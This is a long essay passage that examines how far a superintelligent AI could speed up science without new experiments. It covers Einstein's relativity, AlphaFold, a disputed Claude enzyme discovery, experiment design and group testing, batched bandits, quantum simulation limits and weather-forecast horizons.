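Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as someone who got unusually far with existing data. General relativity predicts that the Sun's gravity bends passing starlight, which astronomers could check only during a total eclipse. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they write that the theory was not tested on new data for eight years, until the eclipse of 29 May 1919. They argue that the wait did not hold up real progress, because existing observations already showed that the theory was right.

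The eight years seem to run from 1911, when Einstein published a prediction from his unfinished theory. It put the bending at the Sun's edge at about 0.87 arcseconds, half the later value of 1.75 (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He presented the final equations on 25 November 1915, three and a half years before astronomers measured the bending. They had tried to measure it in 1912 and 1914, but were prevented first by rain and then by war. An accurate result in either year would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time.

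Yudkowsky and Soares's Mercury example is stronger. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Newton's theory left 43 arcseconds of this rotation per century unexplained. (titotal's 38 was the first estimate, which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier published in 1859.) Astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan, was causing it. On 18 November 1915 Einstein announced that his new equations gave the right rotation. Anyone who proposed Vulcan could choose its mass and orbit to fit the observations, but Einstein had nothing to adjust, so the match was strong evidence even though the observations were old. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists insist on new observations only because people deceive themselves, and sometimes cheat, when they fit theories to results they already know.

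That insistence would still be of some use to an honest superintelligence. Einstein tried only a few theories. An AI might generate a million, and if each had a 1% chance of matching Mercury's orbit by luck, about 10,000 would match. The AI could choose the simplest of these, but it would need to check its choice against data it had not used in the search. Those data could be new or come from an archive.

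How little data Einstein had is also open to dispute. In *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) stresses that Newton's theory had only one known anomaly. A system that only looked for patterns in the data would have found almost nothing to correct, and might have added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, rather than curved space. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed a creative leap that large language models can't make, although he thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions.

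However, the few data Einstein relied on were very good. Newton had shown to one part in a thousand that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and by Einstein's time Loránd Eötvös had improved this to one part in a billion. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for changes in the speed of light as the Earth moves, and found none. These results would take up little disk space, but physicists needed centuries of building instruments to get them. Einstein's success shows how far reasoning can go once other people have made the right measurements. A superintelligence with only three frames of an apple would not have those measurements.

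Einstein's case supports Yudkowsky better when we look at how long the thinking took. Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907 and finished it in 1915, and he spent most of that time thinking. By 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found equations very close to the final ones, but they rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. The mistake delayed the theory by about two years, and they could have corrected it without any new observations. A reasoner who worked faster and made fewer mistakes might have saved most of the eight years, leaving the wait for an eclipse as the longest part of the project.

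### Proteins and particles

Protein structure prediction is probably the best example of using old data to answer many new questions. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades, biologists worked out these shapes one at a time, first with X-rays and later also with cryo-EM, and deposited them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. By 2020 it held about 170,000 structures. That year AlphaFold 2, a neural network that Google DeepMind had trained on the archive, predicted many unpublished structures about as accurately as experiments could determine them. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to this narrow, specialised body of data.

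The archive was unusually well suited to predicting protein shapes. Each entry pairs a sequence of amino acids with its shape, and all of them fold according to the same chemistry. AlphaFold 2 also compares related sequences from many species. Where two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the shape. The network does less well where the archive contains less useful data, for example on proteins that switch between several shapes.

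Biologists now use the predicted structures as a starting point for further searches. The laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, combined structures from AlphaFold 2 with older software to find unknown Cas13 enzymes, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute. The predictions put existing information into a form that let biologists recognise distantly related proteins. By the data-processing inequality, they contained no information about nature beyond what was in the sequences and the archive.

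Designing new proteins still requires laboratory tests. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes AI models designing proteins to bind to 15 targets. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. If each design has an independent one-in-five chance of working, a batch of 20 has about a 99% chance of containing at least one that works. Existing knowledge can then reduce the work to a single round of tests, at least for the easier targets.

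Particle physics is in a much worse position, which is why Amodei uses it as his example of a field short of data. The Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator, found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has confirmed no particle outside the standard theory. Many rival theories add particles too heavy for it to produce. If the collisions have energy E and the new particle has a mass equivalent to energy M, the particle typically changes the results of the collisions by a fraction of about

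(E/M)²

The change is about 1% when M is ten times E and about 0.01% when M is a hundred times E. By the 1/√N rule, detecting an effect a hundred times smaller takes 10,000 times as many collisions, and shared errors may hide it even then. The rival theories make almost identical predictions for the collisions already recorded. A superintelligence might extract somewhat more from those records than physicists have, but it could not choose between theories that differ only at energies nobody has reached.

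Some of the information was also never saved. Bunches of protons cross inside the collider about 40 million times a second, and each of the two largest detectors keeps full records of only a few thousand of these crossings each second, so later analysis cannot recover the rest.

### A disputed discovery in old DNA sequences

Most scientific archives probably fall somewhere between these two cases. DNA databases hold far more sequences than biologists have examined, but it is often hard to tell from a sequence what it does. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a find in one of these databases. Anthropic had asked its AI model Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 candidate genes, reduced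 these to about 3,500 systems and chose 20 for closer study. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks to months. If an expert would have taken a month, the search was about 34 times faster.

One agent noticed a regularly repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an enzyme that researchers had already described. The arrangement, found mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, looked somewhat like CRISPR, and Anthropic named it ART. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's scientists then went back to a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in infected bacteria without studying ART. Those data showed that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules, and a new test in the bacterium *E. coli* confirmed this.

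AI agents can do such searches only if they can reliably retrieve the data. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several agents to collect sequences from a public virus database, and even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a dedicated retrieval tool.

Within days, the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputed the claim of discovery. He and his team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same system for four years without publishing their findings, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Mestre had also used Claude regularly and shared drafts of his dissertation with it. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs and that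 its biologists had no access to those inputs.

Scripps News reports that Mestre told CNN he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The biologist Ilya Finkelstein made a similar point, noting that four of the six people behind the paper are senior molecular biologists and that its lead author once worked in Doudna's laboratory.

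The dispute affects how much credit Claude deserves, but under either account, the pattern seems to have been discoverable in existing sequences. Comparing Claude's 21 hours with Mestre's four years would be misleading because his team was studying the system as well as looking for it. Anthropic has not yet shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that ART can edit genes. Its scientists still have to find out in the laboratory what the system does.

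## Choosing experiments and running them together

When existing data can't answer a question, an investigator has to run experiments. Choosing them well can reduce both the number of tests and the number of rounds, sometimes enormously.

### Expected information gain

An investigator can calculate how much she should expect to learn from an experiment before she runs it. The statistician Dennis Lindley showed in 1956 how to compare experiments in this way when the purpose is simply to gain knowledge, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts. He used Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy:

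H = −Σ p·log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis, and the sum runs over all of them. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, H is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment ξ is the average fall in entropy:

EIG(ξ) = H(before) − average of H(after)

In Bayesian experimental design, an investigator scores each possible experiment by the mutual information between the unknown and the result, then runs the one with the highest score. This is the same quantity that appears in the data-processing inequality. To calculate it, she starts with her present probabilities and uses a model to simulate the possible results, as *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes. She then works out how uncertain each result would leave her and averages these uncertainties, giving likelier results more weight. The score is the difference between her present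 uncertainty and this average.

A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit of information, and it yields a full bit only when both answers are equally likely and the test makes no errors. A test whose result the experimenter can already predict yields nothing. The time each test takes also matters. A perfect test that yields one bit in ten days is slower than a daily test that is right 90% of the time, because ten independent daily tests that each split the remaining possibilities evenly can yield up to 5.3 bits.

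The calculation covers only the possibilities in her model. The first round of the protein project revealed a fault in the measurements, and a calculation about the best mixture would have missed it unless someone had included such faults in the model. DeBardeleben warns that all the projects in a programme can look plausible and still rest on the same mistaken assumption. He recommends that facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn such an assumption, even though these may score lower.

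### One active compound among a thousand

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, each is equally likely to be the one, and the tests are always accurate. An investigator can test the compounds one at a time, or mix several and test the mixture.

| Method | Tests | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, stopping when she finds it | about 500 on average | about 500 |
| All singly at the same time | 1,000 | 1 |
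| Halving the remaining compounds each time | 10 | 10 |
| Ten pools fixed in advance | 10 | 1 |

A first test of a single compound almost always comes out negative, so it yields about 0.011 bits. Testing 500 compounds together yields one bit, about 88 times as much. Ten halvings are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Halving takes ten rounds if each result determines which compounds go into the next pool. The investigator can instead fix all ten pools in advance and test them at the same time. She numbers the compounds from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, with ten digits. The first pool contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second pool every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If compound 613 is active, pools 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 test positive and the others test negative, because 613 in binary is 1001100101. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative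 one therefore gives the number of the active compound. If each test takes ten days, she has the answer in ten days instead of a hundred.

The ten pools work because each provides different information. Ten identical pools of 500 would each yield one bit alone, but still only one bit together. An investigator planning a batch therefore has to maximise the information from all the results jointly, as *CO-BED* (2023) sets out.

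### When pooling fails

The binary code fails if two compounds are active. Compounds 3 and 5 end in 011 and 101, so together they give positive results for all three of the last digits. The results point to compound 7, which is inactive.

Better-designed pools can find several active compounds. The study of pooled testing began in 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples to test US soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory using his method pools the samples in separate groups, tests each pool, and then individually retests everyone in the positive groups. For 1,000 samples in groups of ten, with 10 positives distributed at random, it would need 100 tests in the first round and about 96 in the second.

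Theory allows far fewer. For k active compounds among p, the minimum is about

k·log₂(p/k)

or 66 tests for 10 among 1,000. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (2018) reports that one round can achieve this when k grows no faster than about the cube root of p, though the result is for very large collections and allows a small chance of error. If active compounds are more common, one round needs more tests than a series of rounds, but two rounds are enough to reach the minimum, as *Optimal group testing* (2019) proves. An investigator who can't tolerate any chance of error also gains from a second round. *A New Algorithm for Two-Stage Group Testing* (2019) notes that one-round designs then need far more tests than adaptive ones, whereas two rounds need only on the order of k·log₂ p.

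Noise is a more serious problem. If each test has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten pools give the right answer only 35% of the time. Halving is just as fragile, because one false result discards the half that contains the active compound. The investigator could test each pool five times and take the majority answer, which raises the chance of success to about 92%. This takes 50 tests, but they still fit in one round. Each noisy test provides at most 0.53 bits of information, so no method could reliably find the active compound with fewer than about 19 tests.

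Pooling can also weaken the signal relative to the noise. If 500 compounds share the volume that one would normally occupy, the active compound is 500 times more dilute. If its signal shrinks in proportion while the noise stays the same, the averaging rule requires 500², or 250,000, readings to compensate, so smaller pools would be faster.

Compounds may also interact, so that one blocks another's effect or two that are harmless alone kill the bacterium together. Some candidates cannot share a test at all. Melting 500 alloys together makes a new alloy, and combining the mixtures from the protein project would make a different mixture. A laboratory can still test such candidates side by side, but it needs a specimen for each. Here a better reasoner saves tests mainly by knowing more beforehand. If she can narrow 1,000 alloys to ten equally likely ones, she needs about five tests on average,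 even if she tests them one at a time.

### When later tests depend on earlier results

Some questions take many more tests to answer in one round than in several successive rounds. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within one degree, the highest temperature an alloy can survive for a year, and the answer lies within a range of 1,000 degrees. Testing a specimen shows only whether the limit is above or below the test temperature. If she tests m specimens at evenly spaced temperatures in a round, they divide the remaining range into m + 1 parts.

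| Rounds, one year each | Specimens per round | Total specimens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With one furnace that holds one specimen, she would need ten years. With places for 31 specimens, she would need two years, and to finish in one year she would have to buy hundreds more places. Extra equipment therefore eliminates most of the rounds cheaply, but going from two rounds to one is expensive.

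Machine-learning researchers study this kind of problem as active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labeled. Here each label is the result of a test. Without noise, a learner who receives random examples needs on the order of 1/e labels to find a threshold with an error rate of e, while one who chooses the examples needs only on the order of log(1/e). For an error rate of one in a million, the first needs roughly a million labels and the second roughly 20.

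*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) cautions that savings this large are known only in special cases, such as thresholds. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) reports that for most interesting problems, active learning does almost no better in the worst case than learning from random examples. For example, suppose a material superconducts only in one narrow band of compositions, a thousandth of the whole range. Every test outside the band gives the same negative result and no information about where to look next, so finding the band may take about 1,000 tests. Once a test lands inside the band, repeated halving quickly locates both edges. A theory that suggested a composition inside the band could therefore save nearly all the tests.

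Noise takes away much of the advantage even for thresholds. If every test has the same chance of error, the engineer can repeat each step a few times. But real specimens often behave less predictably near the limit, where some survive and others fail at the same temperature. The closer she gets to the limit, the less each test tells her. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, active learning needs at least on the order of

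d·η²/e²

labels. Here η is the error rate that even the best rule cannot avoid, e is how close to it the learner wants to get, and d measures how complicated the possible rules are. Ten times the precision again takes a hundred times the data. Random examples need on the order of d·η/e² labels when e is smaller than η, so choosing them can reduce the number by a factor of at most about 1/η, or ten if η is 10%.

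A learner looking for a rare category can sometimes find it by testing extremely unusual cases, but *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) shows that even an exponentially small amount of noise could make such tests useless.

An investigator can recover the large savings by leaving uncertain cases unclassified. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, proves that if the learner can do this at a controlled penalty, the number of labels can again grow only as log(1/e), even without assuming low noise. The engineer might report that the alloy survives below 890 degrees and fails above 910, with the range between left undecided, which would often be enough to design a furnace.

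### How few rounds are enough

Theorists have also studied how many rounds a good strategy needs, using bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. Each option, or arm, gives a random reward with an unknown average, and the player tries to minimize the reward lost by choosing inferior arms. The arms could be treatments in a clinical trial, where doctors want to learn which works best without giving too many patients a worse one.

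A fully adaptive strategy updates its choice after every patient. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analyse one that updates only after each batch. It gives every remaining treatment to the same number of patients, drops those that are clearly worse, and repeats. In the last batch, everyone gets the treatment with the best average so far. With T patients in M batches, the worst-case loss grows roughly as

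T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

compared with √T for a fully adaptive strategy. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a single batch loses 100 times as much as full adaptivity. Two batches lose 4.6 times as much, three lose 1.9 times and four only 1.4 times. About log log T batches are therefore enough to come close to full adaptivity, and this number grows so slowly that it stays below six even for a trillion patients.

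Gao and colleagues also show that a strategy needs more batches, about log T, to do as well as possible when one treatment is clearly better than the rest. For 10,000 patients, that is around nine batches. Choosing the batch sizes as results come in hardly helps. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes that clinical trials often have far fewer than log T batches, so the limit matters in practice.

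These results suggest that an investigator can often replace thousands of successive decisions with a few rounds. But they assume a list of options fixed from the start, and in research the early experiments often show which options to consider later.

### Questions that have to wait

Before 1953, biologists did not know the structure of DNA, so nobody could have designed the experiments that later showed which three-letter sequences in genes stand for which amino acids. A larger laboratory could have run more experiments at the same time, but nobody would have known to include these ones.

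When each question depends on the answer to the one before, the minimum number of rounds is the length of the longest chain of questions. An investigator can sometimes shorten the chain by preparing for every answer. For a chain of ten yes-or-no questions, she could run the first experiment together with all the possible follow-ups, which takes 1,023 experiments in one round instead of 10 in ten rounds. With ten possible answers at each step, the same approach would take more than a billion experiments. She must also be able to list the possible answers beforehand, and she will probably miss the surprising ones.

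Sometimes the next experiment needs the physical product of the last one. A plant breeder who wants to cross the best offspring of this year's plants has to wait for them to grow. If she could predict which would be best, she wouldn't have to test them all, but she would still have to grow the ones she wanted to cross. The longest chain of experiments that must be done one after another is hard to estimate, and a superintelligence might shorten it by foreseeing results that surprise people.

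### The devices of Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways a fast thinker could wait less for experimental results. Each works only under certain conditions, which hold more often in some fields than in others.

One option is to look for a faster test that is about as reliable as the slow one. This works when someone already has evidence that the two agree, such as old records containing both results, or understands the process well enough to predict that they will. Otherwise, the investigator has to run the slow test at least once to find out whether she can trust the fast one. She could use the fast test provisionally in the meantime, and might lose little time if it turned out to be reliable.

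They also suggest running many fast but less reliable tests in parallel. If each test has a 60% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority answer of about 130 tests is right 99% of the time. The method fails when the tests share an error. If a drug works in one cell line for a reason that does not apply to people, 10,000 dishes of those cells will all give the same wrong answer. The investigator would need tests that fail for different reasons, which are harder to find than more copies of the same test.

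A third suggestion is to combine several experiments and let the AI disentangle the results. Pooling is one example, and weighing four objects on a two-pan balance is another. Weighing each object separately takes four weighings. If the investigator instead puts all four on the balance each time, in four different arrangements, she can calculate each weight with half the error. Separate weighings would need 16 readings to match that. This works because weights add up. Where the parts interact in unknown ways, several explanations may fit the combined result equally well, and no amount of thought could show which is right. Combining experiments is probably most useful where people already understand how the effects combine but find the analysis too laborious.

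Yudkowsky and Soares would extend the idea to preparation. The AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory. But someone would first have to get the bacterium to work, which could take several rounds of experiments.

Finally, an AI could take its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever one is true, without testing them first. Their example is the GPS satellites, which they say carried two clocks, one programmed with Einstein's theory and one without. In fact, engineers launched a test satellite in 1977 with a clock that had a relativity correction they could switch on. They ran the clock for about 20 days without the correction, found that it gained time at within 1% of the predicted rate, and then switched the correction on. The design let them launch before everyone agreed on the theory, but they still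 measured the effect.

This approach needs a short list of guesses that includes the truth and a design that suits every guess on it. A clock with a switch meets both conditions, but a drug usually doesn't, because a dose that is right under one theory may be useless or poisonous under another. If the ten guesses together have a 90% chance of including the truth, the device has at least a 10% chance of failing, which might be acceptable for a cheap prototype but not for a bridge.

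### A bound on the value of better choices

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a limit on how much better choices alone could speed up research. In his model, an investigator chooses from a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. With probability b she picks the best productive one, and otherwise she picks at random. Her chance of making a productive choice is therefore b + (1 − b)r. An investigator with high skill b_h finds the next productive hypothesis sooner than one with low skill b_l by a factor of

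M = (b_h + (1 − b_h)r) / (b_l + (1 − b_l)r)

With b_h at 0.9 and b_l at 0.1, M is 1.7 if half the hypotheses are productive, 6.2 if one in 20 is, and 8.9 if one in 1,000 is. It never exceeds b_h/b_l, which is 9.

Luuk also simulated investigators searching among 100 real hypotheses and 900 worthless ones. They knew ten of the real ones at the start and could test some of the others only after confirming earlier ones. An investigator who always chose perfectly needed an average of 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit and 902 when it took 100, or about nine tests in both cases. The slow setting also had more interactions between hypotheses, but test time accounts for nearly all of the difference. An investigator with a skill of 0.1 needed 8,753 units in the slow setting, so perfect choices saved about 90% of that time but could not reduce the rest.

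The simulation illustrates the argument well, but these results follow largely from its assumptions. The ceiling of 9 requires the weaker investigator's skill, b_l, to stay at 0.1 however hard the problem becomes. Given one productive hypothesis among a million, she would still find it in about ten tests on average. A real person's chance of picking it would surely be much lower. If b_l fell to 0.001, the ceiling would rise to 900. If b_l fell to zero, M would be about b_h/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks.

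In the model, intelligence affects only which hypothesis the investigator tests next, and each test gives a yes-or-no answer about that hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number needed only by a constant factor, but with pooling the factor grows with the size of the problem. Pooling cuts about 500 tests to 10 for the 1,000 compounds, and about 500,000 to 20 for a million. It would not help his perfect investigator, who never wastes a test, but nobody can choose perfectly without already knowing the results. Luuk himself calls perfect choice unrealistically generous.

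He acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. He replies that someone would first have to validate the new method with slow tests. But that validation need not be repeated for every later test. If three tests of 100 units each were enough to validate a method that takes 10 units per test, the nine remaining tests would take 90 units instead of 900, for a total of 390 including validation.

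The simulated investigators also run one test at a time. Luuk replies that running tests in parallel often raises throughput without reducing latency. That is true of a single test, but a series of independent tests finishes sooner when they run in parallel. If the longest chain in which each test depended on the one before contained only three of the nine tests, an investigator with enough equipment could finish in 300 units. Even if all nine could run together, she would still have to wait 100 units, unless she found a faster test or a way to predict the result without one.

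## Simulation in place of experiment

Astronomers can calculate the solar eclipses of the next hundred years because they know the laws of motion and the present positions of the Sun, Moon and Earth, and because the calculation takes little computing power. An investigator can compute a result instead of waiting to observe it when she knows the laws and the starting state and has enough computing power. Outside astronomy, she often lacks at least one of these.

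### The cost of exact chemistry

Physicists have known the laws behind ordinary chemistry since the 1920s, but applying them exactly takes an enormous amount of computation. The simplest quantum system, such as an electron's spin, has two levels, up and down, and its state takes two numbers to describe. Each additional system doubles the count, because the joint state has a number for every combination of ups and downs. Fifty systems take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, numbers, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes. Three hundred systems would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

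Chemists therefore approximate, usually with density functional theory, which replaces the full state with the density of electrons at each point. The computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with twice as many electrons takes about eight times as long. The theory is exact in principle, but one term in its formula for the energy is unknown. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, note that chemists choose among hundreds of approximations to this term, often with the help of experimental results.

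Small errors in energy matter because the speed of a reaction depends on it exponentially. Transition state theory gives the rate as

k = (k_B·T/h) · exp(−ΔG/RT)

where ΔG is the energy barrier that the molecules must cross, T is the temperature, and k_B, h and R are constants. At room temperature, a barrier of 25 kilocalories per mole means an average wait of about four days. A barrier of 26 means three weeks. Chemists therefore aim for errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which they call chemical accuracy.

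Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network called Skala to supply the missing term. Its error on a standard benchmark was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, lower than that of leading methods that need more computation. This error is a weighted average, so it is not directly comparable with the target of 1. The network learned from about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from calculations that need much more computation, and its accuracy improved as the team added more. Doing these demanding calculations once can thus allow many later ones to run with little computation.

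Better reasoning can also reduce the amount of computation a simulation needs. Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia using a cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms, the FeMo-cofactor. Some researchers suggested that ordinary computers could never simulate it because it has so many unpaired electrons. The standard model of the cluster has 152 places for electrons, each full or empty, so describing a state exactly could take up to 2¹⁵² numbers. In *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026), Zhai, Li and colleagues realised that the lowest-energy state lies close to one of many fairly simple arrangements. They ranked the candidates with hundreds of less demanding calculations and used the most demanding methods only on the best ones.

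Zhai and colleagues estimate that their result is accurate to about 1 kilocalorie per mole, but it relies on extrapolation. The lowest strict upper limit they calculated for the energy was 8.8 kilocalories per mole above the estimate. The model also leaves out most of the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms, although they studied both separately. Nobody can measure the model's total energy in a laboratory, so the main check is whether different methods of calculation agree.

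### What quantum computers would change

A quantum computer could store the state of 50 two-level systems in 50 error-free quantum bits. *What the foundations of quantum computer science teach us about chemistry* (McClean, Rubin and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation on such a machine as a "digital experiment". The machine could finish some calculations in seconds that would take an ordinary computer longer than the age of the universe. But reading out the answer is a quantum measurement, so the Heisenberg limit applies and ten times the precision takes at least ten times the work. The advantage is also much smaller for design than for simulating a known molecule. In an unstructured search, a quantum computer would still need on the order of a thousand steps to find the best of a million candidates.

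Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, estimated what it would take to simulate seven molecular models on a quantum computer. The FeMo-cofactor would take 1.4 days on a machine with 6 to 16 million physical qubits, most of them needed to correct errors. At an optimistic price of $7,000 an hour, the run would cost about $230,000. Ordinary computers would still be cheaper for the other six models, and whether they would be cheaper for the cofactor depends on the classical method used. *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of 6,808 qubits and 23.6 hours, using qubits that resist one type of error. However, that estimate is for a smaller model and leaves out the preparation of the starting state, and nobody has built either machine.

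### Simulating faster than nature

Simulating a quantum system for a time t normally takes a number of steps proportional to t, and fast-forwarding means doing it in far fewer. In 2007 Dominic Berry and colleagues proved that no method, even on a quantum computer, can fast-forward every system in a certain broad class. *Efficient simulation of sparse Markovian quantum dynamics* (2016) extends this limit to systems that interact with their surroundings, as most real ones do. McClean and colleagues give an intuitive reason for the limit. If one computer could always simulate another faster than the other runs, a simulation of a simulation would be faster still, and enough layers would finish any calculation in almost no time.

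Atia and Aharonov (2016), in *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements*, worked out what an exponential speed-up would imply. They considered a path of up to 2ⁿ points, with a short program that gives each point's neighbours. Someone who starts at one end and follows the path point by point could need up to 2ⁿ steps to find the other end. She could instead let a quantum system spread along the path. If she could fast-forward the system, she could also measure its energy extremely precisely, which would leave it spread symmetrically about the middle of the path. When she then measured its position, she would have at least a one-in-ten chance of finding it at least halfway to the end. She could start again from there, and about 100n attempts would almost certainly be enough to reach the end. For n = 50, that is 5,000 attempts instead of up to about 10¹⁵ steps.

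Finding the end of such a path is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists doubt that quantum computers could solve all such problems quickly, so they also doubt that general fast-forwarding is possible. But nobody has proved that either is impossible.

Running more operations at once doesn't generally help. Chia, Chung and colleagues (*On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation*, 2023) showed that for some systems the number of successive steps must still grow almost in proportion to the simulated time t. Their proof for systems whose parts interact only in small groups, as in much of physics, relies on the assumption that certain cryptographic calculations cannot run in parallel.

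All these results concern the worst case. *Fast-forwarding quantum evolution* (2021) points out that a class of systems can obey such a limit and still include some that a computer can simulate much faster. For molecules, though, simulating every detail would be far too slow. The natural unit of time for their electrons is about 24 attoseconds (an attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second). A quantum computer that took one microsecond to simulate each unit would need about 1,300 years to simulate one second.

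Chemists rarely need every detail. McClean and colleagues point out that iron can take months to rust, but that a chemist can often use transition state theory to predict a reaction's rate from a few energies. They argue that such shortcuts work because earlier observations have shown which details matter. In that sense, old experiments let chemists skip most of the simulation.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a broader and less formal claim, which he calls computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he treats natural processes as computations and argues that many are as sophisticated as any computation that could predict them, so a predictor would have to work through all the steps. As an illustration, he trained a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a simple rule updates repeatedly. The network continued simple patterns correctly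 but got complicated ones only roughly right.

One small network is weak evidence about what a much better reasoner could do, and Wolfram's general principle is a conjecture. Even if he is right, irreducibility only limits how far the number of steps can be reduced, so a computer can still work through a model of a glacier's movement far faster than the glacier moves. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system has aspects that can be predicted with little computation, and he thinks AI may help to find them.

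### Chaos and weather forecasts

Weather forecasters know the basic laws of moving air and have enough computing power to make useful calculations, but they do not know the exact state of the atmosphere. Small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so starting data a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about ten times the period in which errors double. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing initial errors tenfold would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes by up to five days, which corresponds to a doubling time of about a day and a half.

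If the doubling time stayed the same, forecasters could reach any horizon with precise enough data. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think they could not. Errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones, and they soon spread to larger scales. In a standard theory of turbulence, errors in features half as large take only 0.63 times as long to spread to the next scale up. If errors take a time τ at the largest scale, then even infinitely detailed measurements would give a horizon of only

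τ·(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) ≈ 2.7τ

With τ at five days, the limit would be about two weeks. Lorenz estimated about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for storm systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The result depends on how the atmosphere's energy is spread across scales. If small features had much less energy than this theory assumes, each halving would add the same amount of time and there would be no finite limit.

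Machine-learned models can forecast the weather with far less computation because they learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of motion. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its model, AIFS, into regular use in February 2025. The Centre reported that AIFS outperformed its conventional model by up to 20% on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In December 2025 the US agency NOAA introduced its own models and said that one set of them extended useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours.

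Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim argued in 2025 that the two-week limit may be wrong. They used GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, to search for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. These conditions reduced ten-day forecast errors by an average of 86%, and forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days. But they chose the conditions by looking at the weather that followed, which a forecaster can't do. When they gave the same conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, errors fell by at most 21%, so much of the improvement probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. The real atmosphere may therefore not be predictable as far ahead as it appears to be in such models.

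### Virtual cells

The laws of physics apply to cells too, but a human cell contains roughly 100 trillion atoms, and nobody can measure where they all are or calculate what they will do. Biologists need simpler rules for how genes, proteins and drugs affect one another, but they don't know most of them. "Virtual cell" models are designed to learn these rules from experiments in which biologists change the activity of one or two genes and measure how thousands of others respond. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs to test in hundreds of cell types, so a reliable model could replace a great many experiments.

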